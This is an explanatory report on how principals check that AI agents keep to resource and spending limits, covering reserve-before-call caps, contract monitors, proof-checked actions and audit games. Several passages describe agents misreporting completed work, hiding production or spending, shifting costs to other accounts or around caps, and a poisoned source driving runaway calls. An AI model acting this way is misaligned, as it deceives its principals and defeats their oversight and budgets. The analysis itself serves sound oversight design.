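# Checking that an AI agent keeps to its production and resource limits

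## The problem: a limit, an agent and what the overseer cannot see

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It plans, calls other programs, reads the results and chooses what to do next. People who give work to an agent often limit the goods it makes, the money it spends, the computing time it uses or the material it draws from a store. Checking that the agent kept to a limit is harder than setting one, because the agent usually has better information than anyone else about what it did and how much the task needed. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, with managers, tenants and doctors as the agents, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

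Overruns happen in ordinary use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up costs their users had not intended. The causes were mostly engineering faults, such as a loop that keeps retrying a failed call, and the worst case cost one user about $2,150. Khan chose the projects partly because their users had complained about cost, so the cases show that overruns recur but not how common they are.

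The *principal* is the person or organisation that sets the task and the limit. The *agent* is the AI system that acts for the principal. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the relationship between a principal and an agent as a contract in which the agent does a job for the principal and receives authority to make some of the decisions. That authority creates the problem, because an agent that can choose how to do the work can also choose how many resources to use.

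### A workshop with three limits

Suppose an AI agent runs a small metal workshop. It orders steel, schedules the machines and sends the owner a monthly report. The owner allows it to make at most 1,000 parts a month, using 2 kg of steel for each, and to spend at most $5 on model calls (paid requests to a language model) for each planning task.

The 1,000 parts are a limit on output. The $5 is a limit on the total consumed, or *budget*, and it resets with every task. The steel allowance is a ratio, which comes to 2,000 kg in a full month. The owner might also limit the rate, say to 50 parts a day. An agent that idles for three weeks and makes 1,000 parts in the fourth would keep within the monthly limit but break the daily one.

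Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write the rule for several resources at once. Each resource *i* has a budget *b<sub>i</sub>* and a running total *c<sub>i</sub>(t)*, the amount the agent has consumed by time *t*. The agent complies if

*c<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ b<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*.

Ye and Tan's sample budget has 100,000 tokens (the units of text in which providers bill), 50 calls to outside services and $5.00 of external cost. The rule covers each resource separately, so an agent with dollars left over still may not use an extra kilo of steel. Ye and Tan declare a violation when consumption reaches the budget (*c<sub>i</sub> ≥ b<sub>i</sub>*), so an agent that uses exactly its budget both satisfies the constraint and triggers a violation. An owner who means "at most 1,000" parts has to make sure that the thousandth does not trigger one.

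### Hidden action and hidden information

In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguished two things that a principal may be unable to see. One is *hidden action*, where the principal does not observe what the agent did. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot check a doctor's diligence. He added that something besides the agent's action must also affect the outcome, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. If every part took exactly 2 kg of steel and none went to scrap, the owner could calculate the number of parts made by weighing the steel in the stockroom. Scrap, recuts and a drifting scale make that calculation unreliable.

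Under *hidden information*, the principal may see the action clearly and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a planned economy, in which factories know more than the central planner about what they could produce and have reason to hide it, because they want easier targets. In the workshop, suppose the agent has found a way to cut each part from 1.7 kg and has not told the owner. The monthly 2,000 kg now yields 1,176 parts. The owner can watch every kilo leave the store, find that the total matches a report of 1,000 parts at 2 kg each, and miss the other 176.

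The overseer lacks some information even before the agent starts work. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an organisation adopting a trained model cannot tell, without further investigation, how far the model will behave as the organisation wants.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) disputes the idea that an AI agent is easier to oversee than a human manager because engineers can inspect its internal states. It argues that seeing those states would not let a principal reliably infer the agent's intent. An owner can check a limit on parts without knowing the agent's intent, as long as the count is good. It is harder to check how much steel a part really needs, and the objection has more force there.

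Writers also disagree about whether the economic theory fits an agent that may have no interests. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, hold that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but that its conduct still diverges from the principal's wishes because instructions are incomplete, the agent takes in material the principal never sees, and the principal does not observe its steps. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues nearly the opposite. Developers train agents to optimise an objective, so the theory's assumption of a maximising agent may fit AI agents better than it fits people. Both accounts are consistent with the workshop making 1,176 parts. The dispute matters more for remedies, because a penalty works only on something whose behaviour responds to penalties.

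### What the gap costs

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and a residual loss. An owner who buys a scale and pays a clerk to read it is monitoring. Jensen and Meckling also count budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so the 1,000-part limit itself qualifies. Bonding is what the agent's side spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad conduct. With an AI agent, the developer or operator would normally pay for this, and might seal the counter on the press or put down a deposit. Darapaneni and colleagues also treat constraints built into the agent as bonding.

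*Residual loss* is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. It includes harm from surplus parts the agent still makes and from parts an overcautious agent never makes.

Jensen and Meckling thought it generally impossible to remove the divergence between an agent's decisions and the owner's interests at zero cost. The owner therefore aims to keep the combined cost of the divergence and its prevention low, and perfect compliance may be too expensive. If surplus parts cost the owner $200 a month, a $900 monthly inspection that stops all of them costs more than it saves.

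### Four ways to break a limit behind a clean report

Suppose the monthly report lists 1,000 parts, 2,000 kg of steel and no planning task costing more than $5. Every figure is within its limit, but the agent may still have broken a limit.

**A count can be wrong without anyone acting in bad faith.** A sensor on the press misses one part in fifty, so a reading of 1,000 means about 1,020 parts in the crates. Spending figures can also be wrong. Khan notes that cost-tracking programs usually accept the provider's usage figures without checking them, and that a cancelled call may never return a final figure. Some models also produce hidden reasoning text, which the provider bills for but the usual cap on output length does not limit.

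**Undeclared use** is production or consumption that does not pass through any meter the principal reads. The agent might run a second press that has no counter, using the steel it saved by cutting parts from 1.7 kg. It might pay for model calls through an account whose bill goes elsewhere. If the report doesn't mention something, the owner cannot assume it didn't happen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding-agent sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The agents' summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. The figures were no different for sessions that later needed human correction, so a sparse report is normal and does not help identify the bad sessions.

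**Consumption on another party's account.** A planning task costs $7. The agent charges $4.80 to planning and $2.20 to machine maintenance, and both accounts stay within their budgets. It could also ask a supplier's agent to do the planning and let the supplier pay. Ye and Tan require that the total consumption of all the agents on a job stay within the job's budget. This rule would catch the charge to maintenance if the total included that account, but it would miss the planning done by the supplier's agent unless the total also included the supplier's account.

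**A convenient reading of the limit.** The agent counts as a "part" only what passed inspection and shipped. It reports 1,000 parts but made 1,060, including 45 scrapped rejects and 15 spares kept on a shelf. Or it splits one planning job into two "tasks" and spends $10. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved. Better meters don't help here, because every number in the agent's report is true under the agent's definition. The owner has to define what counts as a part beforehand, and will probably not think of every case.

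Most of the evidence that agents misreport comes from programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database's set-up routine when the routine discarded every command it was given. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, counts 679 reports of agents misstating what they had done. In one, the agent had failed to update one of 15 files, despite claiming it had.

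*MCAIR* (2026) turns the idea into a formal test. One variable records whether the log of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it finished the task, and another records whether its final report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful when it claims completion and the log does not support that claim, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. For a limit, the report is instead unfaithful when it understates how much the agent used. These studies are about whether agents did the work. It is reasonable to infer from them, though they do not show, that agents which misstate the repairs they made would also misstate the steel they used.

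### Missed violations and false alarms

Any check on the workshop can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a month in which the agent broke the limit but the check raised no alarm. A *false alarm* is a month in which the check raised an alarm even though the agent kept to the limit.

Suppose the owner weighs the steel each month, and the readings follow a bell curve around the true weight with a standard deviation of 20 kg. The readings centre on 2,000 kg if the agent makes exactly 1,000 parts at 2 kg each, and on 2,050 kg if it makes 1,025. The owner picks a threshold and investigates whenever a reading is above it.

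| Alarm line | False alarms, in months with 1,000 parts | Missed violations, in months with 1,025 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,020 kg | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 2,040 kg | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 2,060 kg | 0.1% | 69.1% |

Lowering the line from 2,040 to 2,020 kg makes the check stricter. It cuts the share of violations missed from nearly a third to a fifteenth, but leads to about two false accusations a year against an honest agent. Moving the line reduces one error rate only by raising the other. With a better scale that brings the scatter down to 10 kg, and the line at 2,025 kg, both error rates fall to 0.6%.

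The *detection probability*, the chance of finding a violation, rises with the size of the violation. At the 2,020 kg line, the owner catches 25 surplus parts 93% of the time but five surplus parts only 31% of the time. The 31% is barely twice the rate at which an honest agent sets off the same alarm.

Alarms are harder to interpret when overproduction is rare. If an owner has 100 such workshops and two of them overproduce by 25 parts, the 2,020 kg threshold produces about two true alarms and sixteen false ones.

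Holmstrom (1979) discusses an earlier model, by Harris and Raviv, in which the monitor's information does not depend on chance events outside the agent's control and exposes any shirking with some positive probability. The stockroom scale's reading does depend on chance, because bad luck with scrap changes it just as surplus parts do.

### Keeping the limit and doing the task

An agent can keep to its limits and still do the job badly, for example by making 700 parts when customers ordered 900. It can also do the job well but break its limit, as when it delivers 1,060 flawless parts on time. Ye and Tan treat resource limits as prohibitions and success criteria as obligations, and in their scheme an agent fulfils its contract only by satisfying both. An agent that does nothing would pass a check of the limits alone, while a check of the results alone would not show what resources the agent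 used. Limits and success criteria also conflict when the budget is tight, since an agent that cannot finish the job for $5 must either stop short or overspend.

### Four views and three disputes

There are four main views about how a principal should go about the checking.

- Enforce the limit from outside: a mechanism the agent does not control should stop any action that would break it.
- Audit now and then, and attach penalties heavy enough that breaking the limit does not pay.
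- Count the resource itself, by means that do not pass through the agent or its records.
- Build agents that keep their limits even when nobody is in a position to check.

The disagreement between them is mainly about three questions. The first is whether the principal can trust the usage record, which most enforcement and much auditing rely on. The second is what happens when several principals or monitors divide the oversight and each sees only part of what the agent does. The third is whether checking fails once the agent is more capable than the principal.

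## The view that limits should be enforced from outside the agent

Supporters of *enforcement* want every limit to be backed by a mechanism that the agent does not control and that blocks any action that would break the limit. For example, an owner could fit a press with a counter that cuts the power after 1,000 strokes. The press then cannot make a thousand-and-first part, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's monthly report, which might be dishonest and could reveal a violation only after it had happened.

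Proponents argue that the owner then needs to know very little about the agent. The press stops at the same stroke whether the agent misread its instructions or a malicious email redirected it. The method also doesn't depend on whether an AI agent responds to penalties. Ye and Tan point out that operators usually create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so the agent may no longer exist by the time anyone reads the bill. They propose halting the agent instead. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further and argue that because compensation cannot undo every harm, agreements with agents need a mechanism that prevents the breach, whatever the agent intends.

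### Reserving money before a call runs

The press counter is simple because each stroke makes one part. A paid model call is harder to control because the provider calculates the price only after the call, from the number of input and output tokens. A mechanism that acts before the call has to use an estimate. Khan built one that works in five steps.

1. It estimates the most that the call could cost, from the length of the request and the cap on the length of the answer.
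2. It reserves that amount by subtracting it from the remaining budget. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call and sends nothing to the provider.
3. It runs the call.
4. It records the charge that the provider reports.
5. It refunds the difference between the reservation and the charge.

A failed call forfeits its whole reservation, which can only lead to underspending.

The argument that this keeps spending within the budget is short. Let *S* be the charges recorded so far, *H* the reservations still open and *B* the budget. A call with estimate *r* runs only if

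*S + H + r ≤ B*.

Reserving an amount *r* for a call adds it to *H*, the total on hold, and the test ensures that *H* plus *S*, the amount already spent, does not exceed the budget *B*. When the call ends, the system subtracts *r* from *H* and adds the actual charge to *S*. If the charge is no larger than *r*, *S + H* does not rise, so spending never passes *B*, even with many calls running at once.

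Suppose the workshop owner caps a planning task at $5.00, the program reserves $1.00 for each call, and each call turns out to cost $0.20. The first reservation lowers the balance to $4.00, and the refund raises it to $4.80. After 20 calls the balance is $1.00, just enough to reserve the twenty-first. That call leaves $0.80, so the program refuses the next one, although $0.80 would cover four more calls at the real price. The agent has made 21 calls and spent $4.20. Without refunds, it would have made only five calls and spent $1.00.

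Reserving five times the real cost is realistic. Khan puts the default estimate at four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of estimates were far too high. Refunds eventually return the unused money, but it is unavailable while the call runs. With $1.00 reservations, a $5.00 budget allows at most five calls at once. An estimate that adapts to past calls lowered the median to 2.1. Having the provider count the tokens beforehand made the reservation almost equal to the real cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

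A tighter estimate also leaves less room for error, and the guarantee depends on the estimate never being too low. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles the estimate based on the request's length. In testing, the true count was at most 1.88 times the undoubled estimate, on requests with complicated tool descriptions, so doubling was enough by a small margin. A Python simulation of the same procedure with a coarser estimate overspent on two of the three providers because the estimate was wrong, although the subtraction was correct.

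### Checking after each call

Many cost-control tools add up the charges after each call and stop the agent once the total reaches the cap. Suppose the workshop agent has spent $4.90 and starts a call that costs $3.00. The total reaches $7.90 before the tool blocks the next call. The agent can therefore exceed the cap by almost the price of its most expensive call.

Checking later is sometimes good enough. With the $0.20 calls above, it would have let 25 calls run and stopped at exactly $5.00, compared with 21 calls under reservation. The case for reserving is strongest when one call can use up a large share of the budget, or when the owner cannot tolerate any overrun.

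Khan compared reservation with five other tools on a task in which the agent keeps retrying a failed step, with a spending cap of $0.02. Each of the five exceeded the cap in all 30 of its runs, while reservation never exceeded it. Two of the five tracked cost after each call, and the other three counted steps or turns, which are a poor measure of spending. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, spending reached nearly 14 times the cap under step counters.

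Khan did the thirty runs with the model's randomness turned off, so repeated runs were almost identical, and a cautious reader would count them as one observation per tool. A further 160 runs at four levels of randomness are better evidence. In those runs, reservation produced no overruns and refused no call that it should have allowed.

### Two sub-agents and one balance

Reservation can still fail if several agents draw on the same budget. Suppose $1.00 remains of a $5.00 cap, and the workshop agent gives a planning job to each of two sub-agents. Both read the balance before either has spent anything, calculate that a $0.90 call will fit, and make the call. Together they spend $1.80, so the task ends at $5.80.

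The fault is the gap between reading the balance and changing it. A *lock* closes the gap by letting only one program at a time read the balance and reserve from it. The first sub-agent reserves $0.90, and the other finds only $0.10 left and is refused. The owner could also split the dollar beforehand into two allowances of $0.50, but then neither sub-agent could afford a $0.90 call, and no work would get done.

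Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the versions with a safeguard reserved 31.

| Arrangement | Cap | Calls that ran | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
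| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

These runs were nearly deterministic too, so the table demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs. Both safeguards also blocked calls that would have fit under the cap. A cap of 60 had room for two calls, but the lock allowed one and the split allowed none. The version without a lock overshoots only when the three calls combined exceed the cap, so a developer who tested it with a generous cap would see nothing wrong.

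Khan's own remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses a value twice. Khan made the budget such a value, so a programmer who lets two sub-agents spend the same balance gets an error message before the program runs. This only prevents mistakes in sharing a budget. On single-agent work, a four-line Python counter with the same estimate also kept to the cap in all 30 runs. For one agent, then, the owner needs only a careful estimate and a counter that checks the balance before any of it is spent.

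### What the catalogue of overruns can support

Khan built the catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 frameworks and related projects that developers use to build agents. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Besides the 63 overruns, these include 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken cap, 14 requests for a cap, and 5 borderline cases.

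A second person coded the entries again without seeing the original labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84 for the type of report (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement or feature request) but only 0.44 for the cause of the overrun. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, but the low agreement on cause makes that ranking unreliable. Khan says the figure of 63 comes from a separate editorial grouping, so the high agreement on report type does not directly validate it.

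The catalogue cannot give a rate of overruns, partly because of how its projects were chosen, but also because it lacks commercial products with private trackers and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without the cost keywords and found qualifying reports in 12. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how often overruns happen, since a project with one report and a million uneventful runs counts the same as one that overruns daily. Khan adds that the catalogue contains no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid. This is weak evidence against existing caps, since a user whose cap worked has no reason to file a complaint.

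Attackers can also cause overruns. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, calls the lack of proper controls on an application's resource use *unbounded consumption*. SC Media reports that the category rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to sixth in 2026. The security company Forcepoint simulated one such attack, in which a research agent reads a poisoned source that keeps suggesting more topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow a chain of topics, and an automatic cut-off, it made one call for $0.02.

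The size of that difference means little, because Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price per call for the demonstration, and the protected agent did almost no research. Forcepoint had also not seen this attack outside the laboratory. OWASP's figures on long sessions are more useful for designing a cap. The cost of a turn can climb from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the agent reprocesses a growing history each time. If the rise is steady, a 100-turn session costs about $25. A limit on the running total would catch this even if every turn stayed within a per-request limit.

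### Putting the budget in a contract

Ye and Tan put the budget inside a wider agreement that also says what the agent should deliver. Their contract has seven parts:

*C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)*.

For a planning task in the workshop, *I* is the input the agent receives, such as the order book, and *O* is the form and minimum quality of the schedule it must return. *S* lists the tools the agent may use, *R* sets its resource budgets, and *T* sets the time allowed. *Φ* defines success, and *Ψ* lists the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

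A contract starts as *drafted* and becomes *active* once the resources are available. It then ends in one of four states: *fulfilled* if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, *violated* if the agent uses up a budget first, *expired* if time runs out, and *terminated* if somebody cancels it. The owner can therefore tell from the final state whether the agent failed at the job or used up a budget.

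When an agent delegates, the rule that all the agents together stay within the job's budget becomes a conservation law for each resource *r*:

*Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub><sup>(r)</sup> ≤ B<sup>(r)</sup>*.

Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of the budget and dividing the rest among the sub-agents, either equally or by the expected difficulty of each subtask. With a $5.00 budget and a $0.50 reserve, an equal split would give three sub-agents $1.50 each. If one finishes after spending $0.60, its unused $0.90 goes into the reserve, raising it to $1.40, which a slower sub-agent can draw on. Sub-agents may start further sub-agents, but only out of their own allowances.

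The contract alone does not guarantee a check before each call. Ye and Tan acknowledge that token use is unknown until a call returns, so their monitor can stop the next call but not one already running. This is hard to reconcile with Khan, who describes the same software as refusing calls in advance and found that it kept to the cap as well as reservation did. In one comparison, part of the software failed in every trial, and Khan enforced the cap with separate code built around the software's contract definitions. That result is therefore stronger evidence about checking before each call than about the software as released.

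Ye and Tan ran four experiments.

| Task | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 70 problems; one agent writes and another tests. With a contract: 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds. Without: no token limit and 6 rounds. | Mean tokens fell from 34,606 to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. |
| Research reports | 50 topics; three agents work in sequence under a joint limit of 100,000 tokens, compared with agents under no limit. | The allowances never added up to more than the joint limit. One agent used 56,000 tokens of an allowance of 40,000. |
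| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three settings, from no extended reasoning and 30 seconds up to medium reasoning and 90 seconds. | The agents solved 70%, 76% and 86%. |
| Crisis messages | 24 urgent scenarios, with and without a quality threshold and a limit on rounds. | The contract saved 23% of tokens with no detectable loss of quality. One agent without a contract never submitted its message. |

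The token budget is very unlikely to have caused the 90% saving that is the coding experiment's main result, because the agents under contract used 3,461 tokens on average, about 7% of what the contract allowed. The saving more likely came from the lower limit on rounds and from prompts that told the agents how much budget remained. The experiment does not separate the effect of the limit on rounds, which is enforced, from that of the prompts, which rely on the agent's cooperation.

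The contract may also have lowered the agents' success rate. They solved about 37 of the 70 problems with it and 42 without it. That difference could be chance (*p* = 0.13), but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points. Agents with more time and reasoning also solved more of the logic puzzles, which suggests that limits can reduce success.

Ye and Tan report "zero conservation violations" in the research experiment, but the phrase refers to how the software divided the budget, not to whether every agent stayed within its share. The agent that used 56,000 tokens went 40% over its share before the monitor halted it, as one would expect when the check comes after the call. The monitor did prevent further token use, which may be all that an owner worried about a runaway agent needs.

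### Proving that an action is safe before it runs

Reservation requires comparing two numbers, but many agreements contain conditions that are harder to check. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel agency's agent that may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the client's passport only to the consulate. They propose requiring the agent to prove, before each action, that the action meets every condition of the contract.

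The parties first write down a model of each tool, which describes every state that the system might pass through while the tool runs. The model has to include fees, failed requests and changes that other people cause in the meantime. The agent sees only part of the current state, which Ciliberto and colleagues call its *view*. Leaving aside delays, the agent must prove the following about a proposed action *i*, given its view *v*:

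For every active state *s* that matches *v* and satisfies the contract, the model allows at least one state *s′* during the action, and every *s′* it allows satisfies the contract.

The proof has to cover every state that would look the same to the agent, so the agent can't rely on a lucky guess about what it cannot see. The conditions must also hold during the action, not just at the end. The words "at least one" are needed because, if the model allowed no states for some action, "every allowed state is safe" would be vacuously true, and the action would pass without anyone having described its effects.

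A program called the Airlock writes out the statement that the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the action only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the agent does the difficult work. Conditions may change while the agent is working on a proof, so the proof must also cover a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps during that time.

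For a plain spending limit *B*, an agent that has already committed *b* and wants to pay up to *q* has to prove that *b + q ≤ B*. An agent that has committed €1,300 of its €2,000 limit cannot make a €900 booking, and a simple counter would also refuse it. Proofs are worth the extra effort when conditions interact, or when no one can write a simple rule in advance that separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

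Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout, even if the agent is trying to break them. The theorem covers only the recorded state, which may show €1,900 spent when a hotel has actually charged €2,100. They need three further conditions to extend the guarantee to actual money.

*Fidelity* means that the record remains a correct description of the world. In their payment example, the Airlock writes each payment into a ledger before it asks the provider for, say, a single-use card with a spending limit. For payment *j*, let *a<sub>j</sub>* be the amount merchants have charged, *u<sub>j</sub>* the limit on the card and *r<sub>j</sub>* the amount in the ledger. The record is faithful if

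*a<sub>j</sub> ≤ u<sub>j</sub> ≤ r<sub>j</sub>* for every *j*.

The Airlock has to write the entry before it gets a receipt, because otherwise there would be a working card that the ledger did not cover. If the provider lets merchants exceed the limit by 5%, the ledger has to include that 5%.

*Adequacy* means that the conditions in the contract are enough to secure what the parties care about. For the ledger, this follows by addition, since total charges are no more than total reservations, which are no more than *B*. The limit still holds after the contract ends because the ledger has already allowed for charges that arrive late. Adequacy is much harder to establish for a vaguer aim, such as a pleasant trip, and proving that the agent kept the contract would not make up for a badly chosen condition.

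*Isolation* means that the agent can affect the system only through the Airlock. If the agent also has the owner's card number, it can pay a merchant directly, and the ledger will no longer match what the owner has spent. Extending the model to include such payments does not help, because the agent could then overspend at any moment in the model, so no proof could succeed and every action would be blocked. The remedy is to run the agent in a closed environment and keep the payment credentials outside it.

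Under these conditions, engineers have to trust the provider, the tool models, the software and the closed environment instead of the agent. This is often worthwhile, because they can examine these once and reuse the result for any agent. But no proof by the agent can show whether a card provider enforces its own limits, because the provider is an outside company.

### Hidden reasoning and the size of the reservation

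An estimate based on the length of the visible answer is too low for models that also produce hidden reasoning. Khan puts the hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible text. Suppose a task has $1.00 left and the workshop's program reserves all of it. If the visible answer costs $0.20 and the reasoning costs ten times as much, the charge is $2.20, and the task goes $1.20 over its cap even though the program checked beforehand.

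Providers offer settings that limit how much a model reasons, and Khan recommends these as the main control, with reservation as a backup. The program then adds the maximum reasoning cost to each estimate. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents. This restores the guarantee if the provider respects the setting, but it makes the reservations much larger. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the real cost for reasoning models. At 40 times, calls that cost $0.05 need reservations of $2.00, so a program with a $5.00 budget stops after 61 calls with $1.95 unspent.

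An operator who bases the reservation on typical past calls may reserve far too little for a malicious one. SC Media describes an attack that takes a simple request and adds an instruction to question every step of the reasoning, which makes the model use far more reasoning tokens than the request needs.

### Channels that the cap does not cover

A cap controls only what passes through it. A locked steel store that releases at most 2,000 kg a month enforces the steel limit but not the limit on parts, because the agent can make surplus parts by using less steel for each. To cap the parts, the owner has to put a counter on every press the agent can reach.

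Software budgets have the same weakness. A cap inside the agent's own program has no effect on code that calls the provider with a different account key, and Khan says that code outside the protected part of the program can create new budgets or go around them. Caps that the provider enforces are harder to evade but coarser. They usually apply to a whole account, cannot set separate budgets for agents within one session, and do not add up spending across providers. Khan therefore recommends an outer cap at the provider and finer ones inside the operator's program, though the inner caps still depend on the provider reporting its charges truthfully.

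Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring isolation, which is practical in a data centre, where an operator can cut off the agent's network access. A workshop is harder to isolate because it has doors, delivery vans and suppliers who take orders by telephone. Someone has to find every such route before a cap can close them all, and there is no warning if one is missed.

### Work left unfinished

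A refusal can be a false alarm. In the $5.00 example, the program refused the 22nd call, which would have cost $0.20, even though $0.80 remained. When Khan tried the system on 40 small tasks with a cap of five cents, it completed 22, refused 18 and spent about four cents. If a budget is smaller than one reservation, the program refuses everything, including small jobs that the budget could have covered.

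Stopping a job halfway can be worse than not starting it. Suppose the workshop agent has cut 400 blanks and cannot afford the model call that schedules the drilling. The steel has been used and no parts are finished, so the owner has lost more than the call would have cost, despite keeping to the budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues deal with part of this by reserving enough money to stop in an orderly way. If a running job has cost *b* so far, can cost up to *r* per minute and needs up to *h* minutes to shut down, the contract requires

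*b + rh ≤ B*.

If a rented computer costs $0.10 a minute, needs five minutes to save its work, and has a budget of $5.00, shutdown must begin by the time the bill reaches $4.50. A controller that checks the bill once a minute needs an extra minute's margin, so it can wait for the next check only if the bill is no more than $4.40. The agent cannot spend this reserve on anything else.

An orderly stop saves the agent's work but leaves the task unfinished. The owner can raise the cap, but then once again knows less than the agent about what the task requires. An agent that asks for another $2.00 may need it, or may have wasted part of the first $5.00. The mechanism that enforced the cap recorded how much the agent spent, not how much the task required.

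## The view that occasional audits and penalties can secure compliance

A spending cap blocks necessary overruns as well as wasteful ones. An auditor can tell them apart, but audits cost money, so an owner wants as few as possible. Economists who study audits argue that a few can be enough if the agent cannot predict them and has something to lose when caught in a violation.

Townsend (1979) gave the problem its standard form, *costly state verification*, in which one party knows a fact and the other must pay for an inspection to learn it. In the textbook case, a lender cannot see a borrower's profits. If the loan requires a fixed repayment, the lender needs to inspect the books only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full. Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that the lender can do better by inspecting such claims at random, because a moderate chance of a heavy penalty can be enough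 to keep the borrower honest.

The workshop owner could likewise inspect only when the agent asks for more steel. That rule would miss an agent that makes 1,176 parts from its usual 2,000 kg and reports 1,000, because it never asks for more. To catch it, the owner has to audit some of the months when the report looks normal.

### The inspection game

Suppose that in any month the agent can gain $10 by making surplus parts and leaving them out of its report. If an audit finds the surplus, the agent forfeits the $10 and loses another $90. Each audit costs the owner $2 and has an 80% chance of finding a surplus if there is one. Finding a surplus prevents $50 of harm to the owner. Assume for now that the agent responds to gains and losses as a human manager might.

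Let *g* be the agent's gain, *L* its further loss, *k* the cost of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects a violation, and *H* the harm avoided. If the owner audits with probability *a*, a violation earns the agent on average

*(1 − ad)g − adL*.

This is zero, so that the agent gains nothing by switching either way, when

*a = g / (d(g + L))* = 10 / (0.8 × 100) = 12.5%.

If the agent violates with probability *v*, an audit saves the owner *vdH* on average. The owner breaks even on audits when

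*v = k / (dH)* = 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 5%.

Economists call this an *inspection game*, and these two rates are its only equilibrium. If the owner audited more than 12.5% of months, the agent would always comply, and the owner would cut back because the audits never found anything. If the owner audited less, the agent would break its limits every month. Each $2 audit would then save $40 on average, so the owner would start auditing every month.

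Raising the penalty *L* from $90 to $190 halves the audit rate to 6.25% but leaves the violation rate at 5%. The violation rate depends only on how much audits cost and save the owner, so a heavier penalty lets the owner audit less often but doesn't reduce violations.

| Case | Audit rate | Violation rate | Owner's average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 12.5% | 5% | $2.50 |
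| Penalty of $190 | 6.25% | 5% | $2.50 |
| Audit costs $1 | 12.5% | 2.5% | $1.25 |
| Audit always detects | 10% | 4% | $2.00 |

The last column is the cost of the audits plus the harm they fail to prevent. This owner benefits from cheaper or more accurate audits, but not from heavier penalties.

The result carries over to AI training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same pair of rates for a *solver*, a language model that answers questions, and an *auditor*, another model that decides whether to challenge the answers. They also penalize the auditor for challenging a good answer. In the workshop, suppose one audit in ten of an honest month raises a false alarm, which costs the owner $20 in lost production and the agent its $90. The owner now has less reason to audit, and the violation rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. The audit rate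 must also rise, from 12.5% to 14.1%, because an agent that sometimes pays the penalty even when honest has less to gain from complying.

### Committing to an audit rate

The owner does much better by choosing an audit rate in advance and sticking to it. With the starting numbers, if the owner audits slightly more than 12.5% of months, the agent would lose money on average from any violation, so it complies. The owner's monthly cost falls from $2.50 to about $0.25. A heavier penalty now helps too. At *L* = $190, the owner needs half as many audits and pays about $0.13 a month.

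The promise is hard to keep. Once the agent complies, each audit costs $2 and finds nothing, so the owner is tempted to skip it. If the agent expects this, the violation rate returns to 5%. The owner could commit to the audits by letting a program that nobody can switch off choose the dates at random, or by paying an outside inspector a year in advance, although the inspector may have poor incentives too.

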